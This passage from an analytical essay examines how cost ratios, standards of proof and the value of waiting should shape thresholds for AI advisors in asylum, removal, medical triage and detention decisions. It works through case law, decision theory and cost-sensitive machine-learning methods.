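In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the British government argued that states should be able to weigh the risk to the person against the danger the person poses, and to require stronger proof of risk when the person threatens national security. The Court rejected both arguments. A threshold based on the ratio of harms would rise with the danger, as the government wanted. If a wrongful removal counts as 9 and wrongly letting someone stay counts as 1, removal does less expected harm only when the risk of ill-treatment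 is below 10 percent. If the person is dangerous and letting them stay also counts as 9, that limit rises to 50 percent. Article 3 doesn't allow the limit to change in this way, so a developer should encode it as a fixed limit rather than a ratio that an official could adjust for unpopular cases.

*On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Court decided three cases, against Poland, Latvia and Lithuania, on how the ban applies to "instrumentalised" migration at borders. According to Amnesty International's *Europe* (2026), the Court found that summary returns in this setting breach the ban only if the applicants showed "evident personal vulnerabilities" or could demonstrate a real and immediate threat to life or a risk of ill-treatment. Amnesty International calls the judgments a devastating blow to the absolute prohibition. People whom guards turn back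 at once may have little chance to demonstrate anything, so the protection of an absolute limit can still depend on who gets a hearing.

Asylum seekers also often receive the benefit of the doubt about their account, because few people fleeing persecution can bring proof. British judges distinguish this "ameliorative" principle from the "precautionary" one. In a model, the precautionary principle should affect the threshold, because it concerns the harm of a mistake, while the ameliorative principle should affect the probability, because it concerns how to read thin evidence.

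Suppose 90 percent of genuine refugees and 95 percent of other claimants arrive without documents. If a claimant had a 30 percent chance of being a genuine refugee before anyone asked about papers, learning that they have none should lower that chance only to about 29 percent. An official who treats missing papers as a sign of lying misreads the evidence. Lowering the threshold to compensate would leave that mistake in place and change the result for other claimants too.

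Agreeing on a standard doesn't settle how large the risk is. In *J.K. and Others v. Sweden*, a case about an Iraqi family, the seventeen judges disagreed about how to interpret and apply the Court's principles, and seven dissented (Fernandez Arribas, 2017).

### Two thresholds in British law

Section 32 of the UK's Nationality and Borders Act 2022, which covers well-founded fear, places a stricter test before the low one. The decision-maker must first find, on the balance of probabilities, that the claimant has a characteristic such as a religion or political opinion that could cause them to fear persecution, or that persecutors believe they have it. The claimant's fear must also be shown to be real, to the same standard. If both findings are made, the decision-maker then considers whether there is a "reasonable likelihood" of persecution. The Upper Tribunal confirmed that a one-in-ten chance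 is enough at this second stage.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a frightened claimant really converted to a forbidden religion, and that converts face a 60 percent chance of persecution. If there is no other danger, the overall risk is 24 percent, more than twice the one-in-ten level, yet the claim fails at the first stage. Another claimant has a 60 percent chance of being a genuine convert and comes from a country where converts face a 15 percent risk. That claimant passes both stages with an overall risk of 9 percent, because the first stage treats a probable fact as certain. When the bill was before Parliament, ILPA and Women for Refugee Women's *Briefing for the House of Lords Committee Stage* (2022) warned that the test would wrongly deny protection to people at genuine risk, as happens in the first example.

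Under the Upper Tribunal's ruling, the higher standard applies only to the two questions at the first stage, not to every event the claimant describes. Officials still have to give some weight to events that probably didn't happen. Suppose a claimant reports three unrelated incidents, each 30 percent likely to be true, and any one of them would put the claimant in danger. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. An official who discarded each incident as less likely than not to be true would find no danger. Lord Justice Sedley had made the same point in an earlier case, writing that "no probabilistic cut-off operates here". An advisor should likewise give uncertain evidence some weight and apply the threshold only once for each question, at the end.

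Section 32 also applies only to claims under the Refugee Convention. If a claimant fails at the first stage, the decision-maker must reconsider all the facts under Article 3, using the lower standard throughout. The Act therefore raised the threshold for refugee status but left the threshold for blocking a return to torture roughly unchanged. The claimant with a 24 percent risk would be denied refugee status but could still resist removal.

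An AI model for British cases currently needs both tests, but that may change. According to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), a bill that reached the House of Lords in November would replace refugee and humanitarian protection claims with a single "core protection" model.

Judges sometimes apply the wrong threshold. In the Upper Tribunal's *UI-2026-003170 & UI-2026-003171* (2026), a judge had applied the balance of probabilities to an entire protection claim. In the Court of Appeal's *MAH Egypt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), a tribunal had in substance used too high a standard. Solicitors Journal's *Home Secretary v CP* (2026) reports that the same court approved a correction to 2007 guidance on Jamaica that, read literally, required claimants to prove more than the law does. A developer who trained an advisor on such rulings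 or copied the guidance would have reproduced the error. It's safer to take the threshold from the statute and the higher courts, and to set it separately from the model that estimates the risk.

### Who bears the doubt

Evans Cameron, a Canadian refugee law scholar, argues that even under a very low standard of proof, most of the doubt can still count against the claimant. Canada requires "more than a mere possibility" of persecution, which suggests that the Convention's drafters wanted officials to resolve doubt in the claimant's favour. But Evans Cameron and colleagues explain that Canadian claimants must first prove each factual allegation on the balance of probabilities, and that courts often treat parts of the future danger as facts that must meet this standard too.

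In one of their examples, a woman's former husband will almost certainly kill her if he finds her. She has to prove that he will probably find her and that the police will not protect her. Suppose the chance that he finds her is 40 percent and the chance that the police then fail is 75 percent. Her risk of being killed is 30 percent, three times the one-in-ten level, but she loses because the chance that he finds her is below one half.

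The burden of proof adds to the problem. Refugee hearings have few documents and usually no witnesses, so an official can nearly always say that the evidence is too unclear to decide, and then the claimant loses. Evans Cameron and colleagues compare this with a criminal trial in which the accused had to prove "more than a mere possibility" of innocence. The standard would look generous, but an accused person with no evidence would still be convicted. An agency that takes its cost ratio from the final standard alone can therefore overestimate how much protection the whole procedure gives.

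As a remedy, Evans Cameron proposes that the official compare the claimant's account with the most convincing rival account and accept the claimant's unless the rival is decidedly more persuasive. If both are equally uncertain, the claimant wins.

Evans Cameron and colleagues propose adding AI to this reformed procedure. Officials are often more confident than the evidence warrants, and a model that showed how unreliable any prediction was could reduce that confidence. Suppose an official puts the risk of persecution at 2 percent when the evidence supports 15 percent. Seeing the uncertainty might move the estimate above one in ten and prevent a wrongful refusal. Under present law, however, the same display could harm claimants. It might lower an official's confidence in a claimant's story from 70 percent to 45 percent, and the claim would then fail on the balance of probabilities. The proposal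 therefore depends on changing the law first, as Evans Cameron and colleagues say.

The proposal is a thought experiment, not a trial of a working system. A wider margin of uncertainty doesn't by itself change which choice has the lower expected harm. A 15 percent risk is above a 10 percent threshold whether the model's margin is two points or twelve, so the display helps only if it corrects the official's own estimate. An official who already wants to refuse could cite the display as a reason for doubt.

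The model's estimate of its own uncertainty may also be wrong. The Verfassungsblog article argues that current models judge individual cases poorly when the relevant probability is low, and that language models tend to make up an answer instead of indicating uncertainty. It suggests having software offer an explanation for each possible outcome, so that officials have to reconsider the one they chose. This seems the better use of a model for now, because it resembles Evans Cameron's comparison of rival accounts and doesn't need a precise probability. Most of the improvement would still come from the legal change.

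### Is a standard of proof really a cost ratio?

Blackstone's ratio compares the two errors and leaves out the value of correct verdicts. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that lawyers also underestimate the harm of wrongful acquittals, because some of the people acquitted go on to commit violent crimes. In *The Rules of Trial, Political Morality, and the Costs of Error* (2011), he asked whether requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt does more harm than good.

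Adding correct verdicts to the calculation can lower the threshold considerably. Suppose a wrongful conviction does 10 units of harm, a wrongful acquittal does 1, a correct conviction brings 2 units of benefit by preventing crimes, and a correct acquittal counts as zero. Convicting a guilty person is then 3 units better than acquitting them, and the threshold falls from 91 percent to 10/13, or about 77 percent. But a wrongful conviction can also leave the real offender free, which adds to its harm and pushes the threshold back up, and nobody knows how many acquittals are wrongful. Laudan's argument is a good reason to assign values to all four outcomes, but it doesn't establish a particular lower standard.

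Tribe (1971) objected to quantifying legal proof in *Trial by Mathematics*. He feared that jurors would give numbers too much weight and neglect evidence that is hard to quantify. The same worry applies to a risk score printed beside a refugee's testimony. He also thought that a stated threshold changes what a conviction means, because a society that tries to avoid every wrongful conviction and sometimes fails is different from one that tells jurors to aim for a certain rate of them.

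On this view, an immigration agency that published a 10 percent threshold would be telling some claimants that it accepts a 9 percent chance that they will be persecuted. That would be uncomfortable, but an agency that removes people under an unstated threshold exposes them to the same risk and gives them less chance to challenge it. Tribe's objection is stronger for juries, which decide one case at a time and give no reasons, than for an agency that must configure software for thousands of cases.

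The proof paradox is harder to answer. In a variation on an example from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 50 tickets and kept no record of the buyers. Each spectator is 95 percent likely to have got in without paying. This is above both the civil threshold and Blackstone's 91 percent, yet few people think a court should find a spectator liable on this evidence alone, let alone guilty of a crime. A court that relied only on the probability would have to rule against all 1,000, including the 50 who paid.

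Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, point out that the ticket figures would be the same whether or not this particular spectator had paid, while an eyewitness's report would probably differ. They also consider incentives. If courts based their rulings on attendance figures, nobody would have a legal reason to buy a ticket. But a court that excludes such statistics may rely instead on an eyewitness who is wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

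In asylum cases, a bare statistic is more acceptable as a reason to protect someone than as a reason to remove them. The US Supreme Court accepted one such statistic, the example of the country that persecutes every tenth man, as an illustration of a well-founded fear. It describes a future danger that the claimant shares with the group, and granting protection accuses nobody. The European Court is stricter and accepts general violence as sufficient proof of a real risk only in the most extreme cases.

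A finding that 95 percent of past claimants from a country turned out to be safe is more like the rodeo figures. It would be the same even if this claimant's story were true, and an agency that relied on it alone would refuse every claimant from that country, including the 5 percent in danger. An advisor's estimate for a whole group can therefore be enough to justify protection, but an official who wants to remove someone should also have evidence about that person, even when the probability of safety is above the threshold.

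## Giving extra weight to harm that cannot be undone

A lawyer may need two months to get a court record from a claimant's home town, and if the government removes the claimant in the meantime, the record may arrive too late to help. If an agency gives more weight to the harm of a wrongful removal, it only moves the threshold between removing people and letting them remain. The official still has no instruction to wait for the record, and no way to distinguish this case from one where no more evidence will ever arrive.

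### The value of waiting

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper on investment decisions, studied irreversible choices whose consequences become clearer with time. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their result with a forest that a government can either preserve or clear for farming. The return from farming is known, but nobody yet knows whether the forest contains valuable genetic material. In the OECD's figures, preserving the forest is worth 320 if it does contain such material and 60 if it doesn't, while waiting and then clearing it brings 140 in both cases. A government that waits can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it otherwise, a choice it loses if it clears the forest today.

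The value of waiting, which economists call quasi-option value, is the expected gain from postponing an irreversible act until more evidence arrives. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is hard to reverse and the decision-maker will learn something during the delay. Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide next year with better information, so it should include the value of that chance in the factory's cost.

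The same method works for a removal decision. Suppose a wrongful return counts as a loss of 100, wrongly letting someone remain counts as a loss of 5, and a claimant has a 4 percent chance of persecution. Waiting adds a loss of 1, for housing, staff time and the strain on the claimant. Waiting has an even chance of settling the facts, in which case the official makes the right decision with no further loss. Otherwise the risk is still 4 percent, and the official chooses between return and remaining according to which has the lower expected loss. The last column repeats the calculation for a country that can reliably find people it has wrongly removed and bring them back, which reduces the loss from a wrongful return to 30.

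| Choice | Wrongful return is permanent | Wrongful return is largely repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Remove now | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 |
| Let the person remain | 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 | 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 |
| Wait, then decide | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.6 |

The official should wait if the harm is permanent, but should remove the person now if the government can largely repair the harm, because in that case the delay would do more harm than the mistakes it would prevent.

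The cost ratio also differs between the columns (20 in the first and 6 in the second), but it does not explain the result by itself, because the right decision also depends on what the official could learn by waiting. Suppose the agency considered only removing the claimant or letting them remain, and raised the cost of a wrongful return from 100 to 150 to account for permanence. Removal would then have an expected cost of 6, so the official would let the claimant remain at an expected cost of 4.8, even though waiting would have cost only 3. If instead the ratio were still 20 but no further evidence existed, waiting would cost 1 + 4 = 5, and removing the claimant now would have the lowest expected cost.

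In this simple model, an official should wait if

cost of delay < chance of settling the facts × expected cost of the best immediate choice

Here the right-hand side is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so waiting is worthwhile if the loss from waiting is less than 2. If that loss is 1, the chance of settling the facts has to be above one in four. The rule also replaces the single threshold of 4.8 percent with two. The official should remove people whose risk is below 2 percent, let those above 60 percent remain, and wait when the risk is in between. This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's pair of thresholds for ordering a medical test. The upper threshold has little practical use in asylum cases because the law requires protection at a much lower risk, but the lower one identifies people whom an advisor with only two options would remove too soon.

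Developers should therefore add waiting as a third action instead of penalizing the graver error more heavily. The OECD makes a similar point about quasi-option value in cost-benefit analysis. Quasi-option value is the gain from using a better decision procedure, though people often treat it as one more benefit of preserving a forest. Someone who already compares acting now with waiting doesn't need to calculate it separately. For each case, the advisor needs an estimate of what evidence might arrive, how likely it is to settle the matter and what would be lost by waiting. Rules that require a human to make irreversible decisions don't provide these estimates, and a person who decides at once on the same file learns nothing new.

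Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same economics. Li argues that AI systems built to maximise expected value commit too early because they treat each decision as a one-shot calculation, and that optimisation is the wrong approach when errors are unrecoverable. An advisor that can only recommend removing someone or letting them remain does commit too early. But rejecting optimisation goes too far, because the table's recommendation to wait is based only on expected costs.

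The value of waiting can also be small compared with errors elsewhere in the calculation. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about what they were worth mattered considerably more. An agency with badly calibrated risk estimates or an unexamined cost ratio should probably fix those problems first.

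### How courts decide whether to wait

Courts have long been able to grant a stay of removal, an order that postpones a person's removal from the country while the court considers their appeal. Before 1996, most people who appealed a removal order to an American federal court received a stay automatically, because their appeal ended if they left the country. In 1996, Congress allowed appeals to continue from abroad and abolished the automatic stay.

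*Nken v. Holder* (2009) set the current test for granting a stay, which postpones a person's removal from the US while a court hears their appeal. Jean Marc Nken had fled Cameroon and said that he faced persecution for taking part in protests. The government argued that a court could grant him a stay only if he showed by clear and convincing evidence that the removal order was unlawful. The US Supreme Court rejected this because judges would have to decide the appeal before they could postpone removal to consider it. It held that judges should instead consider four things, of which the first two matter most: how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the person would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and the public interest.

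But the Court also held that removal is "not categorically irreparable". People could continue their appeals from abroad, and those who won could get effective relief because the government would help them return and restore their previous status. The Court took the point about return from the government's brief. In the worked example, the holding amounts to using a cost of 30 instead of 100.

Three years later, the Office of the Solicitor General (2012), which represents the government in the Supreme Court, wrote to correct the brief. The office said that when the government made the statement, it had no established procedure for returning people. Officials had handled cases individually, people had to pay for their own travel, and the government would probably not bring someone back unless their presence was necessary for further proceedings. The office wrote that the government was "not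 confident" that returns had been as consistently effective as the brief implied. Lower courts had meanwhile relied on the Supreme Court's statement when deciding whether to postpone removals.

The immigration enforcement agency ICE issued a directive in 2012 to make returns more reliable. *Victory Denied* (Luo and McMahon, 2014) found that people who had won their appeals were still stranded abroad two years later. Some couldn't afford the journey, asylum seekers had less access to the scheme than permanent residents, and immigration courts often refused to hear cases from people outside the country. Luo and McMahon wrote for a university law clinic that had sued the government over the issue, so they were not neutral, but the government had already conceded in its own letter that return was unreliable. *Victory Denied* asked courts to presume that removal during an appeal is irreparable.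 That seems the right default for an advisor too, until an agency can show from its records that it brings people back. Nken himself avoided the problem because the government agreed not to remove him while his case continued, and he eventually won asylum.

Judges often fail to identify the cases worth waiting for. *Justice on the Fly* (Marouf, Kagan and Gill, 2014) examined 1,646 immigration appeals filed after *Nken*. Courts had denied a stay in about half of the appeals that later succeeded, including appeals about persecution and torture. The government wasn't much better. It had opposed a stay in more than 70 percent of the cases it later asked to send back for reconsideration. About half of the people who won had never requested a stay, so an advisor that waited only when someone asked would miss many of them.

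Some appeal courts use a sliding scale, in which very grave harm can make up for a weaker chance of success. Others require each factor to be strong enough on its own. The sliding scale is closer to an expected-harm calculation, which multiplies the probability of a mistake by the harm it would cause. Suppose someone has a 30 percent chance of winning their appeal and would face torture if removed. A court that requires a better-than-even chance of success would refuse a stay, even though the expected harm is very large.

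Courts that used a sliding scale granted 53 percent of requests for a stay, compared with 11 percent in courts that rejected it. The sliding-scale courts refused fewer people who went on to win and granted more stays to people who went on to lose. The legal test doesn't explain all of the difference, because courts with similar tests also varied widely. One court that rejected the sliding scale granted a stay to every eventual winner in its sample who requested one. But the general pattern matches the trade-off that the threshold formula predicts.

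The European Court of Human Rights can request a similar pause as an interim measure under Rule 39 of its rules when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm. In *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* (2005), it held that Turkey had breached the European Convention by extraditing two men to Uzbekistan despite such a measure, because the extradition had hindered their right to bring a case.

In June 2022, the Court used Rule 39 to stop Britain from sending an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda. One of its reasons was that there was no legally enforceable way to bring him back if he later won in the British courts. The measure was to last until three weeks after those courts gave their final decision, which tied the delay to the information the Court was waiting for. In November 2023, the UK Supreme Court found the Rwanda policy unlawful because there was a real risk that Rwanda would return refugees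 to the countries they had fled.

### How hard it is to bring someone back

Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case shows how much can go wrong after a mistaken deportation, even when the mistake is obvious. In 2019 an immigration judge ruled that the United States could not deport him to El Salvador, where a gang had threatened his family. The government deported him there anyway on 15 March 2025, and he was soon in a prison notorious for its brutality. In *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* (2025), the government acknowledged to the Supreme Court that the removal was illegal and called it an "administrative error". The Court ordered the government to "facilitate" his release from custody in El Salvador. A lower court had also told the government to "effectuate" his return, but the justices thought this might exceed a judge's authority over foreign affairs.

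The government brought Kilmar Ábrego García back in June, nearly three months after removing him, and charged him with human smuggling. According to ABC News' *A timeline of key events in Kilmar Ábrego García's fight* (2026), officials then tried to deport him to several African countries, and a judge dismissed the smuggling case after finding evidence of vindictive prosecution. He left for Spain in November 2026. Even with a court order in his favour, a Supreme Court ruling and worldwide publicity, he did not get back the life he had before the mistake.

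In *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court found that Venezuelan detainees whom the government was about to deport faced an imminent threat of "severe, irreparable harm". The justices cited the government's statement that it could not provide for Abrego Garcia's return, SCOTUSblog reported. The ruling required the government to give the men proper notice and a chance to challenge their removal. By July, according to The Regulatory Review's *Access to Justice, Deferred and Denied* (2025), no plaintiff had yet benefited from these protections. In the economic model, waiting has value only if someone uses the time to examine the case.

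Later cases suggest the problem has continued. ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026) describes a man who returned voluntarily after a wrongful deportation to El Salvador, spent weeks in detention and was then wrongfully deported again. Court documents in the same litigation list at least 107 people whom the government removed before deciding their asylum claims, although a settlement protected 54 of them and may have protected the other 53. *Judge orders ICE to return deported woman, calls conduct 'disgraceful'* (Rahman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 a judge in Colorado ordered the government to bring back a Guinean mother of three from Ghana, where she had never lived.

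These cases reached the courts because something had gone badly wrong, so they aren't evidence of how often returns succeed. The worked example gives the success rate an agency would need. If a successful return reduces the harm of a wrongful removal from 100 to 30, and returns succeed in a share r of cases, the average harm is 100 − 70r. Waiting is the better choice when that average is above 50, which happens when r is below about 71 percent. An agency that wants its advisor to treat removal as reversible should therefore have to show that it successfully returns at least that share of the people it wrongly removes, and nothing in the American experience suggests a rate that high.

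### The precautionary principle as a decision rule

Calculating the value of waiting requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has reliable ones. The precautionary principle is the best-known response to this problem. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage. It doesn't tell an official which measure to choose. Carter and Peterson note that the principle, when treated as a decision rule, specifies when action is rationally required, but that there is no standard version of the rule.

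One precise version is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the removal example, the worst outcome of removing the claimant is a harm of 100, and the worst outcome of letting them remain is a harm of 5. An official following maximin would therefore let the claimant remain, whether the chance of persecution is 4 percent or one in a million. An agency that followed it in every case could never remove anyone who might conceivably be in danger.

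Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, limits maximin to situations that meet four conditions, the first three of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

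A claimant from a country where a civil war has just begun may meet all four conditions. Nobody can estimate the risk, death or torture is a realistic outcome of return, and the state loses fairly little by letting one more person stay temporarily. If a well-calibrated advisor puts a claimant's risk at 4 percent, the first condition is not met, and the official should compare expected losses rather than use maximin. Asylum agencies seldom learn whether their predictions were right, so they should be slow to assume that an advisor's percentage is reliable enough to rule out maximin.

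*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that this version captures people's intuitions about the central cases, and argues that a collection of different precautionary practices captures them better. If that is right, the agency has to tell a developer which precautionary rule it means and when the rule applies, because "apply the precautionary principle" is too vague to implement.

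Some philosophers would give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) calls this risk-avoidance and argues that it supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. One way to quantify it is to square the probability of the better outcome, which gives that outcome less weight. A removal has a 96 percent chance of doing no harm, and 0.96² is about 0.92, so persecution gets a weight of about 0.08 instead of 0.04. The weighted harm of removing the claimant rises from 4 to about 7.8, while that of letting them remain rises only from 4.8 to about 5. Under this rule, the official should let them remain.

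This is less extreme than maximin, because the official could still remove people at very low risk. But it depends on how bad an outcome is, not on whether anyone can undo it. Someone also still has to choose how much extra weight to give. If the people who set the cost ratio had already raised it out of caution, the agency would count the same concern twice.

### If every option carries irreversible risk

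Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, rules out every option. A judge who must avoid any choice that might cause irreversible harm can't release a defendant, who might kill someone, and can't jail the defendant either, since the defendant can never get back the months spent in jail. Sunstein argues that people who find the principle helpful are usually looking at only one of the risks.

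The objection defeats any rule that works as a veto, but maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes and always selects at least one. With Gardiner's conditions attached, it doesn't apply when the safest option is also unacceptable, so the judge has to use another method. Defenders can also require a precaution to pass the same test as the danger it is meant to prevent, which would rule out jailing people on a remote suspicion. These replies remove the contradiction, but they leave the principle offering less guidance in hard cases.

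A related criticism is that the principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) re-examines this argument, which Peterson made in 2006. The conflict is easiest to see in a rule that always prefers the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. Under that rule, an agency would accept any cost to reduce a claimant's risk from two in a million to one in a million. No agency with a limited budget could do this consistently, though someone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can compensate for torture might accept the rule in principle.

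Sunstein's own alternative, a narrower principle for irreversible harm, is more useful to a developer. Under it, people should be willing to give up something to keep their options open, but no more than the value of waiting. In the removal example, the agency should give up at most 2 units for a delay.

### Triage and detention, where delay also does harm

In the removal example, the delay was equally bad whether or not the claimant was in danger. That is reasonable if the claimant waits safely in the host country, outside detention. In other decisions, the harm the decision-maker fears can happen during the wait. The OECD discusses this problem for climate change, where postponing action avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows more warming that may be irreversible. Its solution is to count the damage from delay against waiting.

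A patient at a rural clinic has a 15 percent risk of an emergency. As before, a missed emergency counts as a loss of 10 and a needless referral as a loss of 1. The expected loss is 1.5 if the clinic sends the patient home and now 0.85 if it refers them to hospital. The clinic could also keep the patient for an hour and run a blood test, which adds a loss of 0.1 and has an even chance of showing whether there is an emergency. If the test doesn't show this, the clinic refers the patient anyway. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.525, so waiting looks like the best choice.

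But if the patient is having a heart attack, an hour's delay may permanently damage the heart. If that damage counts as 4 units, it adds 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 to the expected harm of waiting, for a total of 1.125, and the clinic should refer the patient at once. Waiting is the best choice only if the delay does less than about 2.2 units of harm to a patient with a true emergency, or roughly a fifth of the harm of missing the emergency. An advisor should estimate how fast each suspected condition gets worse as well as how likely it is, because a suspected stroke and a suspected slow-growing cancer could be equally likely and need opposite advice.

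Referral often keeps more options open than not referring, because the hospital can still discharge the patient after examining them. Telling the patient to come back tomorrow also leaves referral open, but only if they survive the night. In a crowded department, however, a bed used for observation might delay treatment for someone else with an emergency. Sunstein's objection then applies, since caution towards one patient puts another at risk. The department has to compare the expected harm from both delays, which an advisor that considers one patient at a time can't do.

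Detention is harder, because a court has to put the defendant somewhere while it waits. Suppose a judge wants three days to obtain a fuller risk assessment. By Stevenson and Mayson's figures, a month in jail does about 40 times as much harm as it prevents, even for the highest-risk defendants. If the harm of jail and the risk of violence both grow in proportion to time, that ratio also holds for three days in jail. Those three days would harm the defendant a tenth as much as a serious assault would.

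For most defendants, the cautious way to wait for more information is to release them rather than detain them, and reconsider if new evidence appears. A specific threat can reverse this. Suppose a defendant has just threatened to kill a former partner and has a 1 percent chance of doing so within three days. If a killing counts as 50 assaults, the expected harm from release is 0.5 assaults, five times the harm from the short detention. The judge should then hold the defendant for the assessment, and should fix the end date in advance because every extra day harms the defendant as much as the first.

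## Building the cost ratio into a predictive model

A developer can apply a cost ratio after training, by moving the probability threshold for a recommendation, or during training, by giving some examples more weight than others. With a flexible enough model and unlimited data, both methods would give the same recommendations. In practice the recommendations can differ, and only the first method gives the agency probabilities it can read directly.

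### Moving the threshold or changing the examples

To move the threshold, the developer trains the model on the unmodified data, checks that its probabilities are calibrated, and sets the system to refer every patient whose predicted risk is above 1/11. If doctors later decide that a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, the developer changes the threshold to 1/21 without retraining the model.

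Some learning algorithms output only a yes or a no, with a built-in threshold of one half. For these, the developer can change the mix of training examples until one half in the altered data corresponds to 1/11 in the real world. A theorem that Elkan proved in 2001 gives the size of the change. To make an algorithm with a built-in threshold of p₀ act as if its threshold were p*, multiply the number of negative examples by

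p*/(1 − p*) × (1 − p₀)/p₀

In triage, the negative examples are the patients without an emergency. If p₀ is one half, the second factor is 1 and the first is (1/11)/(10/11), or one tenth. The developer therefore keeps every patient with an emergency and one tenth of the others. For removal, where the threshold is 10/11, the factor is 10, so each past claimant who was in danger counts ten times.

This is what happens to the 1,000 patients from the earlier example:

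| Real risk | Emergencies | Other patients | Other patients kept | Risk in the altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 12 | 588 | 58.8 | 17 percent |
| 15 percent | 45 | 255 | 25.5 | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 60 | 40 | 4 | 94 percent |

A cut-off of one half now selects the two riskier groups, the same 400 patients as before. But the figures in the last column are no longer the patients' real risks. To recover those, the developer has to divide the odds by ten, which turns 64 percent back into 15 percent. A doctor who read 64 percent as a real probability would greatly overestimate the risk, and a hospital that applied its 1/11 threshold to these figures would count the cost ratio twice and refer all 1,000 patients.

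Elkan also derived a general formula for correcting probabilities when the share of positive cases changes. Suppose 11.7 percent of a hospital's patients have an emergency, and the hospital shares its model with a clinic where only 3 percent do. If emergencies and harmless complaints each look the same in both places, a patient with a 15 percent risk at the hospital has a risk of about 4 percent at the clinic. Under the same cost ratio, the clinic should send that patient home, but a yes-or-no model trained for the hospital would still recommend referral.

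The theorem leaves open how to change the mix. Deleting harmless cases is simple but would discard about 795 of the 883 here. Duplicating the emergencies keeps every case, but a model may then overfit to the repeated ones. Weighting the examples avoids both problems if the algorithm accepts weights.

Elkan proved the theorem but still recommended training the model as usual and then applying a threshold, because changing the mix of training cases has little effect on what standard methods learn. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases with a series of questions. Elkan proved that one particular rule for choosing the questions produces the same tree whatever the mix, and argued that under other rules the effect is usually small. The mix matters more when an algorithm prunes the tree to simplify it. If emergencies are rare, pruning can leave a tree that predicts "no emergency" for every case.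 Elkan recommended leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities, so that a branch with two emergencies out of two cases gives 75 percent instead of 100.

### When training with the costs works better

A threshold works well only if the model's probabilities near it are accurate. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that if a family of models includes the true relationship between the evidence and the risk, then with enough data an ordinary model plus a threshold is optimal for every cost ratio. If the family is too simple to include that relationship (misspecification), the best model in it changes with the cost ratio, and moving the threshold may not be enough.

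Suppose a clinic wants a tool that uses only one sign to assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency. The last two columns give the total harm when the clinic uses the best threshold for each cost ratio.

| Sign | Emergencies with the sign | Other patients with the sign | Harm at 1 to 1 | Harm at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart tracing | 50 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 60 | 510 |
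| Chest discomfort | 95 of 100 | 300 of 900 | 100 | 350 |

Ordinary training would select the heart tracing, which fits the outcomes better overall. Patients with a normal tracing still have a 5 percent risk, but that is below the 1/11 threshold, so the clinic would send them home and miss 50 emergencies. No other threshold on this model would reduce the harm. If the developer had weighted the examples by their costs, training would have selected chest discomfort and reduced the harm from 510 to 350. If the model used both signs, setting a threshold would be enough.

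Dmochowski and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with two overlapping clouds of points and a model that could draw only a straight boundary between them, although the true boundary was curved. As the cost ratio moved from one extreme to the other, the best line rotated by 90 degrees. Moving the threshold could shift the original line but not rotate it. They concluded that developers should generally prefer weighted training, which multiplies the penalty for fitting each example badly by the cost of misclassifying it.

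Babii and colleagues extend this approach to methods such as boosting and neural networks. Finding the rule with the lowest total cost directly is computationally intractable in general, so they use the agency's costs to weight a smoother penalty and minimise that instead. They prove that the ideal solution to this easier problem has the correct threshold. They also prove an upper bound on the extra harm a model trained on finite data can do. For linear models, this bound includes the gap between the best linear rule and the best possible rule. Weighting can make a simple model's mistakes less harmful, but it can't close this gap by supplying information the model leaves out.

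For a public agency, a calibrated model with a separate threshold is the better starting point, because officials can inspect the probabilities and revise the ratio. The developer should also train a weighted version and compare the total harm from both on cases held out from training. If the weighted version causes clearly less harm, the developer can use it and recalibrate its output on data with the real mix of cases.

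### Costs that differ from case to case

One ratio may not suit every case an advisor handles. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40 percent, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4 percent.

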